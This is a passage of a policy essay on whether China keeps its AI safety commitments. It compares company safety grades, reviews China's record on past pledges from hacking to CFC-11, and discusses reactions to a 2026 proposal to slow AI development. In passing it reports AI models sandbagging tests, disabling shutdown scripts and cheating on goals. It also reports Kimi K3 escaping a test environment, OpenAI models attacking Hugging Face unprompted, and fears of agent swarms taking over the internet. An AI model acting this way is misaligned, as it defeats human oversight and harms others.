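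| Red lines, and what to do if a model reaches one | Not the focus | The central promise |

The last row shows the most important difference. A company can test a model, publish the results and release it anyway without breaking the Chinese commitments. Under the Seoul commitments, it should decide in advance which results would make the risk intolerable and what it would do then. Singer suggests that China left out red lines because it wanted AI to help the economy and did not want to appear to overregulate the industry.

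Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, although the organizers had approached others. Signatories promised to publish their safety plans by the Paris summit in February 2025, which was the easiest of their promises to check. Zhipu missed that deadline, but so did the French company Mistral.

Singer thought the Chinese commitments might become law, because pledges the same alliance helped write in 2019 and 2020 later fed into rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. So far the main result has been guidance. The pledge also covers few developers. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, though most are probably far from the frontier.

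### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has graded Chinese and American companies on one scale. Outside experts gave these overall grades for its AI Safety Index of December 2025:

| Company | Country | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C |
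| xAI | United States | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | D |
| Meta | United States | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− |

Three of the five American companies did clearly better than the rest, but the other two, Meta and xAI, did about as badly as the Chinese companies, so a poor grade doesn't show that a company's government is reckless. The index also depends heavily on what companies publish, so a company that tests its models in secret gets little credit. The grades predate most of the changes Chinese companies made in 2026.

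Concordia AI's briefings from autumn 2026 record several of these changes. Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance set up a safety department, DeepSeek described how it stops agents from cheating on their goals, and Moonshot limited its Kimi model's use for cyberattacks. The staged release is the most informative of the four, because a company that delays wider access risks losing customers to a faster rival. Moonshot set its limits after Kimi K3 escaped from a British test environment in August, so outside scrutiny may explain them better than the 2024 pledge does.

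Testing by Chinese organizations is less reassuring. A state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it examined lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI. In its own monitoring of frontier models, Concordia AI found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its measures of risk had risen severalfold.

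Some companies are also pursuing the development that TC260 warned about. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. American laboratories have similar ambitions. But no binding Chinese rule prevents Zhipu from pursuing this, so the government is far from acting on its experts' concern.

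### Is this regime security under another name?

The objection that Chinese AI safety really means the Party's safety fits the binding rules well. Both the compulsory assessment and Chen's essay put political risks first. In 2024, TC260 mentioned extinction and engineered pandemics in the same document that set pass marks for content, but it set no pass mark for those dangers. The leadership could have added one if it worried about them most.

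The objection applies less well to the guidance. A model that deliberately performs badly in a test or disables its own shutdown script is a technical problem even if it never mentions politics, so censors would have no special reason to describe such behavior. A party that wants to control everything important in China also has good reason to fear a machine it cannot control. Its interest in staying in power could sincerely motivate it to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, though perhaps not to share information about that risk with foreigners.

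The rules' effects matter more for public safety than the motives behind them. Some measures that the Party wants for political reasons could also reduce the most serious risks.

| Measure | Effect on biological misuse | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before launch | Small, unless assessors add questions about pathogens | Small, because it exempts internal models and tests answers more than actions |
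| Filters on chatbots | Some, but users can remove them from open models | Almost none |
| Guidelines on agents | Small | Useful if companies build reliable ways to stop an agent |
| Liability for harm | Some incentive to take care | Some, but compensation comes only after the harm |
| Labels on synthetic media | None | None |

The guidelines on agents come closest to addressing loss of control. According to The Straits Times, they list "operational loss of control" as a risk and give users the final say over an agent's decisions. That safeguard works only if the agent obeys the user, so the reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts are relevant. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic favors, but Chinese standards let developers commission outside assessments.

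The compulsory assessment could cover more than it does now, because regulators already have staff, filing procedures and the power to keep a chatbot off the market. Schaefer of Trivium China includes a "willingness to slow model releases" among the choices that make sense if Beijing sees AI as a decade-long contest. Beijing already accepts delays for the sake of political control, so speed is not its only priority.

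Regulators could use the same system for frontier risks, but some tests would be better evidence of intent than others. Adding fifty questions about pathogens would make chatbots safer but barely delay companies, so even a government racing to develop AI could easily do it. Testing unreleased models for resistance to shutdown, and halting work on those that failed, would slow leading developers and, unlike the added questions, would be hard to explain as censorship or public relations.

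## Has China kept comparable promises before?

China's record on comparable promises is mixed. It has never used nuclear weapons first, and emissions of a banned gas from its factories fell after foreign scientists traced them. But it put weapons on islands that Xi had said it did not intend to militarize. American officials also accuse it of returning to commercial hacking and of secretly testing a nuclear weapon, which China denies.

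In each of the five cases below, China made a pledge about security or technology that outsiders had some way to check without relying on China's word. These criteria exclude China's promises about Hong Kong and world trade, which sceptics often cite. They also favor promises that are easy to monitor, which governments may keep more often than others.

### Commercial hacking, 2015

At a White House news conference with Xi Jinping on 25 September 2015, President Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage, according to The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Xi repeated the promise in similar words. The promise did not cover spying for military or political reasons. Senior officials would also meet twice a year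 to review how well each side answered the other's requests for help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

That April, Obama had authorized sanctions on foreign hackers, and shortly before Xi's visit newspapers reported that his administration was preparing to use them against Chinese companies. Obama told reporters that the question now was whether actions would follow words.

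*Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, used the company's own records to count 262 network break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise (Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016)).

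However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking. FireEye attributed the decline to such American pressure, public exposure of the hackers, and Xi's reorganization of the armed forces. The promise therefore can't have started the decline, though the threat of sanctions may have helped sustain it.

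The figures are also limited because FireEye could see only part of the world's networks, and hackers who became stealthier would drop out of its count. Some groups remained active, and in 2015 and 2016 one collected files on navigation software from an American technology company. Such files could help an army or a commercial competitor, so it was hard to tell whether collecting them broke the promise or was spying that the promise allowed.

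American officials later concluded that China had stopped observing the agreement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was well outside its bounds. A month later the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking dozens of technology companies in association with the Ministry of State Security. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of fabricating the case. If the American account is right, China kept its promise for two or three years at most.

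### The Spratly Islands, 2015

Xi gave his assurance about the Spratly Islands at the same press conference. China was turning reefs there into artificial islands, in waters that several neighbors also claim, and Obama had objected. Xi said the construction did not target any country and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization". A year earlier, a foreign ministry spokesperson had said the work was mainly meant to improve living and working conditions for people stationed there.

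Satellite photographs soon contradicted him. In December 2016 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, published images of what appeared to be anti-aircraft guns on all seven of China's artificial islands. In May 2018 American media reported that China had placed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of them. In 2022 the American commander in the region called those three fully militarized.

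China did not deny that it had deployed weapons. Its officials said that the facilities were defensive, that China could build what it liked on its own territory, and that American naval patrols were the real militarization.

Xi's wording leaves some room for this defense, because he described an intention, which can change, and did not define militarization. But few listeners in 2015 would have expected missile batteries, and his statement is the clearest broken assurance of the five. The penalty was slight. In 2018 the United States withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise, but taking part mattered far less to Beijing than having bases in a disputed sea.

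### No first use of nuclear weapons, 1964

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. China Daily's commentary *Holding the line* (2026) says the pledge applies "at any time or under any circumstances" and calls China the only nuclear-armed state to have made it unconditionally.

For 62 years, China has kept its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. This is weak evidence that the pledge restrains it, because no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, including those that reserve the right to strike first. China fought the Soviet Union on their border in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979, but nuclear weapons would have made little sense in either conflict. The pledge would be much harder to keep if China were losing a war over Taiwan.

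Outsiders can also look at whether China's forces fit the promise. For decades it kept a small arsenal and stored most warheads away from their missiles, as one would expect of a state that planned only to retaliate. The arsenal is now growing fast. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote in February 2026 that it had risen from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads, and was on course to pass 1,000 by 2030, according to the Star Tribune. This growth makes the pledge harder to confirm from the outside but doesn't refute it, because a larger force can also serve retaliation, as more of it would survive an attack.

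### The nuclear test moratorium, 1996

On 29 July 1996 China carried out its last known nuclear test and announced that it would suspend testing from the next day. In September it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, however small. China and the United States have both signed the treaty but not ratified it. The treaty is not in force, so its inspectors cannot visit a suspected site.

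In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at Lop Nur, its old test site, on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated the test ban treaty. A 2019 American report had said only that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018.

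DiNanno said China had hidden the explosion by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock wave. Liang cites a 2012 American study that found a cavity in rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 400-ton test would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The treaty organization's monitoring network reliably identifies only explosions of about 500 tons or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

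The CTBTO first said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). Eleven days later, after the United States had given an exact time for the alleged test, the CTBTO (2026) reported two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart. The two statements are compatible, because the events were too weak for anyone to identify their cause from the network's data alone.

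Other experts could not settle the matter either. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake. CSIS analysts studied satellite images and found no conclusive evidence for or against the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, notes that newer methods of comparing waveforms can recover events the original processing missed, but still allows that there may have been no event.

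China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing. The United States does have an interest in making the accusation. In October 2025 Trump ordered a return to nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and in March DiNanno told Congress that the United States was preparing for underground tests in response to Chinese and Russian ones (The Washington Times, 2026). But as Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) observe in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, China's reply did not explain the seismic events.

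The two governments have since discussed the suspected tests confidentially, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to get better at detecting small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). Neither the allegation nor China's compliance has been proven yet.

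### CFC-11 and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer by phasing out the chemicals that destroy it. It required developing countries to stop producing and consuming CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Feng's *Ozone-depleting substances test China’s commitment to global treaty* reports that China joined in 1991 and announced in July 2007 that it had stopped making and importing such gases, two and a half years early.

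In 2018 scientists reported that levels of CFC-11 in the air were falling much more slowly than expected, a sign that someone was making it again. Rigby, Park and colleagues (*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, 2019) traced much of the source to eastern China with measurements from stations on a South Korean island and a Japanese island. They used models of how wind carries gases to work out which emissions would produce the recorded concentrations.

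"Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations" (Nature, 2019) found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 metric tons more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions, and new production was the likely cause.

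The motive was commercial. Some foam makers told journalists that they bought CFC-11 from illegal producers because the legal substitute had become scarce and expensive.

Officials first played down the problem. An environment ministry center said large-scale use was "impossible" because sales of legal chemicals matched the output of foam (Hou 2019, *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*). It also said inspectors had checked 1,172 companies in the second half of 2018, found CFC-11 in raw materials at ten, and destroyed two illegal production sites. The authorities had seized about 114 tons of the gas since 2010, under 2% of the extra amount that Rigby and colleagues estimated for a single year. The gap suggests inspectors had missed most of the trade, although they could seize only what was in storage at the time.

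Emissions then fell sharply. By 2019 eastern China was releasing about 5,000 tons a year, no more than before the illegal production began. Foreign scientists had exposed the breach, and Chinese enforcement probably helped end it.

Later measurements of HFC-23, a related and very powerful greenhouse gas, are less encouraging. A 2016 amendment to the protocol requires countries to destroy it as far as practicable when factories create it as a by-product. China reported destroying 99.8%. But *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) estimates that eastern China alone emitted 4,300 tons more in 2022 than China had reported for the whole country. An unknown source might explain some of the difference, according to the paper, but if it doesn't, China was destroying much less than it said.

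### Why some promises held and others failed

| Promise | Precision | Could outsiders detect a breach? | Cost of keeping it | Penalty for a breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hacking | Medium | Partly, by tracing break-ins | High | Threat of sanctions in 2015 | Observed for a time, then broken, according to the United States |
| Spratly Islands | Low | Easily, by satellite | High | Slight | Broken |
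| No first use | High | Immediately | Low in peacetime, perhaps very high in war | Possible nuclear retaliation | Kept, but never severely tested |
| Nuclear testing | High | Only above a certain size | Low in 1996, higher now | Damage to reputation; foreign tests | Disputed |
| CFC-11 | High | Yes, from air samples | Low for the state, higher for companies | Embarrassment and pressure from other members | Broken by companies, then largely restored |

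Easy detection alone was not enough to make China keep a promise. It built the Spratly bases in plain view because they were valuable and the penalty was small. CFC-11 emissions were also easy to detect, but the government gained almost nothing from the illegal foam factories, so it had good reason to act once scientists had exposed them.

The hacking case suggests that the threat of a penalty can work while it lasts. Trade secrets were worth as much to Chinese companies in 2016 as in 2018, but by 2018 Washington was already imposing tariffs in a trade war with China. China may have felt that it had less left to lose. This explanation is plausible given the timing, but the evidence doesn't prove it.

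A breach was easier to establish when the promise was precise. Zero production of CFC-11 was an unambiguous standard, whereas Beijing still disputes what counts as militarization.

### Do treaties change what states do?

A promise that a government keeps may still have changed nothing. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states obey most treaties most of the time because most treaties ask for little. They were responding to scholars who had concluded from this high compliance that enforcement matters little. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done without the treaty. States usually gain more by cheating on deeper treaties, so it takes a larger penalty to stop them.

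Jana von Stein raised a related problem in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). Beth Simmons had found that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against certain currency restrictions were more likely to obey it. Von Stein pointed out that governments tend to accept the rule when they are already prepared to comply. Once she allowed for this, most of the apparent effect of accepting the rule disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that year by comparing governments that had accepted the rule with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect.

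China's record has examples for both sides. Its moratorium on nuclear tests began on the day it finished a series of them, so it may have promised only what it had already decided to do. But the promise has become harder to keep. China has carried out 45 known tests, against more than a thousand by the United States, and designing new warheads with so little data gives it more reason to test now than it had in 1996. The hacking promise partly reflected a decline in hacking that was already under way.

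The Montreal Protocol is better evidence that a treaty can change conduct. China closed a legal industry under it and later closed illegal producers after foreign measurements exposed them. But a fund under the protocol helped developing countries pay for the change, so China's compliance doesn't show that it would have done the same without that help.

### Where the AI commitments fit

| AI commitment | Precision | Could outsiders detect a breach? | Cost of keeping it | Penalty for a breach | Closest past case |
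|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Low | Hardly | Very low | None | None; it asks for less than any of the five |
| Action Plan and WAICO agreement | Low, apart from WAICO's dues | Little to detect | Very low | Slight | None |
| Training places promised in July 2026 | High | Yes | Low | Embarrassment | None |
| Lima statement | High | Hardly | Low | Slight, unless a disaster follows | No first use |
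| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Low | Hardly | Possibly high | Slight | Spratly Islands |
| Channel for AI incidents | Low until the two sides define an incident | Partly, if the incident becomes public | Moderate | Slight | The 2015 dialogue on hacking |
| Companies' safety commitments | Medium | Partly | Moderate for companies | None | CFC-11 |

China will probably keep most of the promises at the top of the table, because they require little of it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's reasoning implies that observers should learn almost nothing from this compliance. The Spratlys are a poor precedent for doubting the Lima statement, because China wanted the island bases but has shown no sign of wanting computers to launch its missiles.

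The Spratly case is more relevant to Shenzhen. Both involve a spoken assurance, with undefined terms, about something the Chinese army values. If China decides autonomous weapons are worth having, the assurance reported from Shenzhen will do little to stop it.

Talks can also stop for reasons unrelated to their subject. In July 2024 China broke off discussions with the United States about reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. China could likewise suspend an AI incident channel in the next crisis over Taiwan, when both governments would most need it.

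The CFC-11 case may be the most useful comparison for any future limit on what AI companies build. The Chinese government can make a promise sincerely and still fail to police companies that profit from breaking it. Foreigners detected the foam makers' violations because CFC-11 drifts across the sea to South Korea, but an AI model on a private server gives off nothing they could sample. They can download and test the models that Chinese companies release openly, but they would need inspections or whistleblowers to check unreleased ones.

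### How far five cases support a forecast

Sceptics often make a base-rate argument, using China's past conduct to estimate the odds that it will keep its next promise. Five cases are too few to estimate those odds precisely. Suppose an observer counts the no-first-use and CFC-11 promises as kept, the hacking and Spratlys promises as broken, and the nuclear testing promise as unresolved. If the observer initially treated every rate of promise-keeping from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the best estimate after two kept promises and two broken ones is 50%, with a 95% chance that the true rate lies between about 15% and 85%.

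The estimate also depends on debatable judgments. It rises to 57% if the observer decides that China has not tested, and falls to 43% if the observer decides that it has. Leaving out no first use, on the ground that the pledge has never come under severe pressure, lowers the original 50% to 40%.

The calculation leaves out the differences between the promises. Five cases are too few to show statistically which of the four features mattered most. The record is more useful as a warning about particular kinds of promise, above all those that are vague, valuable to break and carry little penalty if broken.

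### The American record

Beijing can make the same base-rate argument about Washington. At the 2015 press conference, Obama also called for full implementation of the Iran nuclear deal and recalled an American pledge of $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries deal with climate change. His successor, Donald Trump, stopped payments to the fund after the United States had paid a third of the pledge, and later, in 2018, abandoned the nuclear deal.

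Such reversals have continued. In 2025 the United States was the only country to vote against a UN resolution supporting the test-ban treaty, which it signed in 1996. Its last treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and according to KION, the administration has made clear that it will no longer observe its limits. Trump has discussed arms sales to Taiwan with Xi, although the United States assured Taiwan in 1982 that it would not consult Beijing about them.

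American AI policy has been no steadier. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

American presidents often announce that they are leaving an agreement, while Chinese officials tend to deny a breach or dispute what the promise meant. A partner can respond sooner to an open withdrawal. But Chinese negotiators know that an American promise on AI may last only until the next election, so they have less reason to make major concessions in return.

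## Do the commitments count against the claim that China is racing?

The commitments count against one part of the race narrative, that China's leaders neglect AI safety. They also give some reason to doubt that any agreement with China would be worthless. But they are almost no help in judging whether China's leaders want to be first to superintelligence, or whether they would exploit American restraint. Better evidence on both questions comes from China's economic plans, its use of scarce chips, and its reaction to a September 2026 proposal to slow AI development worldwide.

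### The strongest argument and the strongest reply

The best case against the claim that China is racing combines two arguments that critics usually make separately. Tse starts with domestic regulation, writing that regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 noncompliant AI products and that China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke start with economic goals, writing in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and that its top leaders have not made AGI a national target.

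If both arguments are right, China's international commitments make sense as part of a wider policy. The government wants AI for economic growth and thinks accidents could endanger that growth, so it has its own reasons to want rules. If it cared nothing about safety, it probably would not have done so much at home, where few foreigners were watching.

The strongest reply is that a government could do all of this and still race. Chhabra (2025), who had led the American delegation in Geneva, told senators that the Party "knows where it is behind" and is mobilizing vast national resources to catch up with and overtake the United States. Nothing China has signed would hinder such an effort.

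This reply explains why the commitments don't refute the claims that China aims to be first and that it would exploit American restraint. It doesn't support either claim, because a record that fits China whether or not it is racing isn't evidence that it is racing. It also doesn't support the claim that China neglects safety, since a state can develop AI as fast as it can and still test its models.

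### Do China's leaders neglect safety?

The claim of neglect is hard to defend if it means that China's leaders don't care about the dangers of AI. They have warned their own officials about these dangers, and a state-backed laboratory has published test results that embarrassed Chinese companies. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), sees "more common ground than people might assume" between the Chinese government and the American company heads who want to slow AI down.

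The commitments don't refute a weaker version of the claim, that Chinese leaders care but do too little about the gravest risks. Tse's figure of 3,500 products shows that regulators do take AI off the market. But China's binding rules mostly concern content, data and labelling, so the figure is poor evidence that regulators would stop a model because it could help someone make a pathogen. The weaker claim may also be true of the United States. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told The Guardian that neither government seems prepared for a real loss of control, according to The News International.

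Chinese concern may also be sincere but mainly about other countries' laboratories. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, suggests that Beijing sees an American laboratory under pressure from investors and competitors as the most likely source of an uncontrollable AI that could threaten the Party's rule. If so, Chinese leaders could fear losing control of AI and still see little reason to slow Chinese companies.

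### Do they aim to be first?

None of the international commitments deals with who should build the most powerful AI, so evidence about whether China is racing to build it has to come from elsewhere. AI+, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The plan is to spread AI through many industries, most urgently to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. A government that sees AI this way would care more about how many factories use it than about which country trains the best model first.

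The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI, but that phrase may be less ambitious than it sounds in English. The Chinese term for AGI (通用人工智能) translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could describe a system that is useful in many industries without surpassing people.

Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, reports that a Chinese AI expert told a meeting in Tokyo that China's biggest AI companies are pursuing AGI, but that the idea of AGI drives neither Party policy nor local government investment. The audience was mostly foreigners interested in cooperation, so the expert may have wanted to reassure them. Confident claims that China is racing also deserve caution. In 2017 Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan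 Project", according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

A country can promote wide adoption of AI and race to superintelligence at the same time. Businesses that pay for AI provide money for training larger models, and the same data centers can both train models and run them for customers. The United States already combines the two goals. Its 2025 AI Action Plan seeks "global dominance" largely by getting the world to use American technology, while American companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars to pursue AGI. China could also have a frontier project that it leaves out of its published plans.

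### When a shortage of chips looks like restraint

China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, so its modest spending on frontier AI doesn't reliably show what it wants. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times more powerful than the best from Huawei, China's main chip designer, and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip still lagged behind the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

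A country in that position would train smaller models and focus on cheap applications even if its leaders badly wanted to win. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on ever more computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs, because they have fewer chips and less capital. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

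How a government divides its chips is better evidence of its intentions than how many it has. Suppose, with invented figures, that one country has a million advanced chips and uses 20% of them for frontier training, while another has 100,000 and uses 80%. The first trains on 200,000 chips and the second on 80,000, so the first will probably build the stronger model even though the second is trying harder.

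China shows little sign of trying as hard as the second country in this example. A government that was short of chips and determined to be first would probably gather them into a few large projects. Transformer found no concerted move by Beijing to centralize computing power. The delay over buying Nvidia's H200 chips also suggests a lack of urgency. But Beijing might have left the chips dispersed because it believes that competition between companies produces better models. The evidence against an all-out sprint to superintelligence is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence against a long race is much weaker.

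### The United States signed too

The United States under President Biden also signed the Bletchley Declaration and affirmed the Lima statement while trying to win the AI race. In January 2025, two months after Lima, Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". They had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch", as Transformer recounts.

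This symmetry is a serious objection to treating China's signatures as evidence of restraint. The United States under Biden signed such texts while it was racing, so signing them doesn't show that a government isn't racing.

Defenders of the commitments can answer that China did more than sign them, because it also wrote rules and tested models. But the United States has done this too. The Trump administration declares at the start of its AI plan that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". According to the Center for American Progress, the administration later took two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks and had OpenAI agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. So a government that says it is racing still held back some of its country's best models. If China delayed a model for a few weeks on safety grounds, that would be evidence of concern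 about safety, but it wouldn't show that China had left the race.

The objection also weakens the race narrative. If American officials could sincerely fear a catastrophe while trying to win the race, Chinese officials can too. But one signatory that is racing proves only that racing and signing are compatible, not how often they go together.

### The proposal to slow down

The most direct test so far of China's attitude to restraint began with an essay published on 12 September 2026 by Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, without halting training altogether, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve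 months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet.

His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
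3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

The plan did not treat China as an equal. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing" America's lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. His stated reason was that America and other countries would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead.

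Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also called for slower development that weekend. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Altman suggested Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Amodei wanted the two countries to agree on a "speed limit", or at least promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons.

The first Chinese response was a 13 September editorial in the state-run *Global Times*, which called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said it was full of provisions for containing China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry was asked about the essay the next day. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering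 will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) says he called on all parties to promote "open and inclusive development". In the published remarks, Guo did not discuss how fast China should develop AI, rule out every kind of limit or make a counterproposal.

The American government had dismissed the idea before Guo spoke. On 8 September, before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On 13 September, Trump said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

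On 24 September, before his talks with Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). This was Trump's description of China's position. Xi said publicly that day that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) read this as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries, although a government can promise human control without promising to slow down.

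After the summit, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He also rejected combining the two countries' AI efforts, explaining that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)).

The episode was a poor test of whether China would exploit American restraint, because the American government never offered any. It shows only that Beijing disliked a private citizen's plan to combine a slowdown with tighter chip controls.

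### Three explanations for China's response

China may have rejected the plan because it is racing. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a chance "to reshape the technological balance of power", and that China does not need American permission to speed up or slow down. A leader with that view would reject almost any terms for slowing down.

But a state that hoped to exploit American restraint would have done better to praise the plan, encourage American companies to slow down and carry on with its own work. In the stag hunt, a hunter who plans to catch rabbits wants the other to hunt stag. Beijing instead attacked an American who was urging his own industry to slow down. It may have thought that a slowdown was too unlikely to be worth encouraging, or it may not have wanted to praise an essay that also called for tighter chip controls. Even so, its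 response slightly weakens the claim that China is waiting to take advantage of American caution.

A second explanation is that China distrusts any proposal that would preserve an American lead. There is good evidence that preserving the lead was part of the plan. Anthropic has argued elsewhere that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they stop China from evading export controls and copying American models. Xin Qiang, a US specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, objected to such plans in similar terms, telling the *Global Times* that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages" (Chen Qingrui (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

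Some American supporters of a slowdown expect the same objection. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The distrust also extends beyond Chinese officials. An engineer at DeepSeek wrote that frontier AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and that Anthropic and OpenAI could not be trusted to provide it.

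China's stated conditions fit this explanation. Around the start of September, the state broadcaster CCTV posted two principles for talks with the United States. Negotiators should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and Washington should first prove that any rules would bind American companies equally. According to the Center for American Progress, the post also raised the possibility of "joint testing and possible regulation" of dangerous capabilities. A government intent on racing would have little reason to mention such regulation unless it expected the talks to fail. But a broadcaster's post is not an official offer, and a government can set conditions to avoid an agreement.

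Third, China may fear dependence on the United States more than delay. Lian Jye Su of Omdia, a technology research company, called AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing would not put at risk after years of narrowing the gap. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Castillo and Chan that each country wants to prevent the other from gaining a "tech chokepoint" over it. She said Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety could mean if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power.

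The fear of dependence is different from the fear of an American lead. A deal that let China catch up using American chips would satisfy a government worried about the lead, but not one worried about dependence, because Washington could later withhold the chips. The delay over the H200 supports this third explanation, since Beijing has apparently accepted slower progress in return for more independence.

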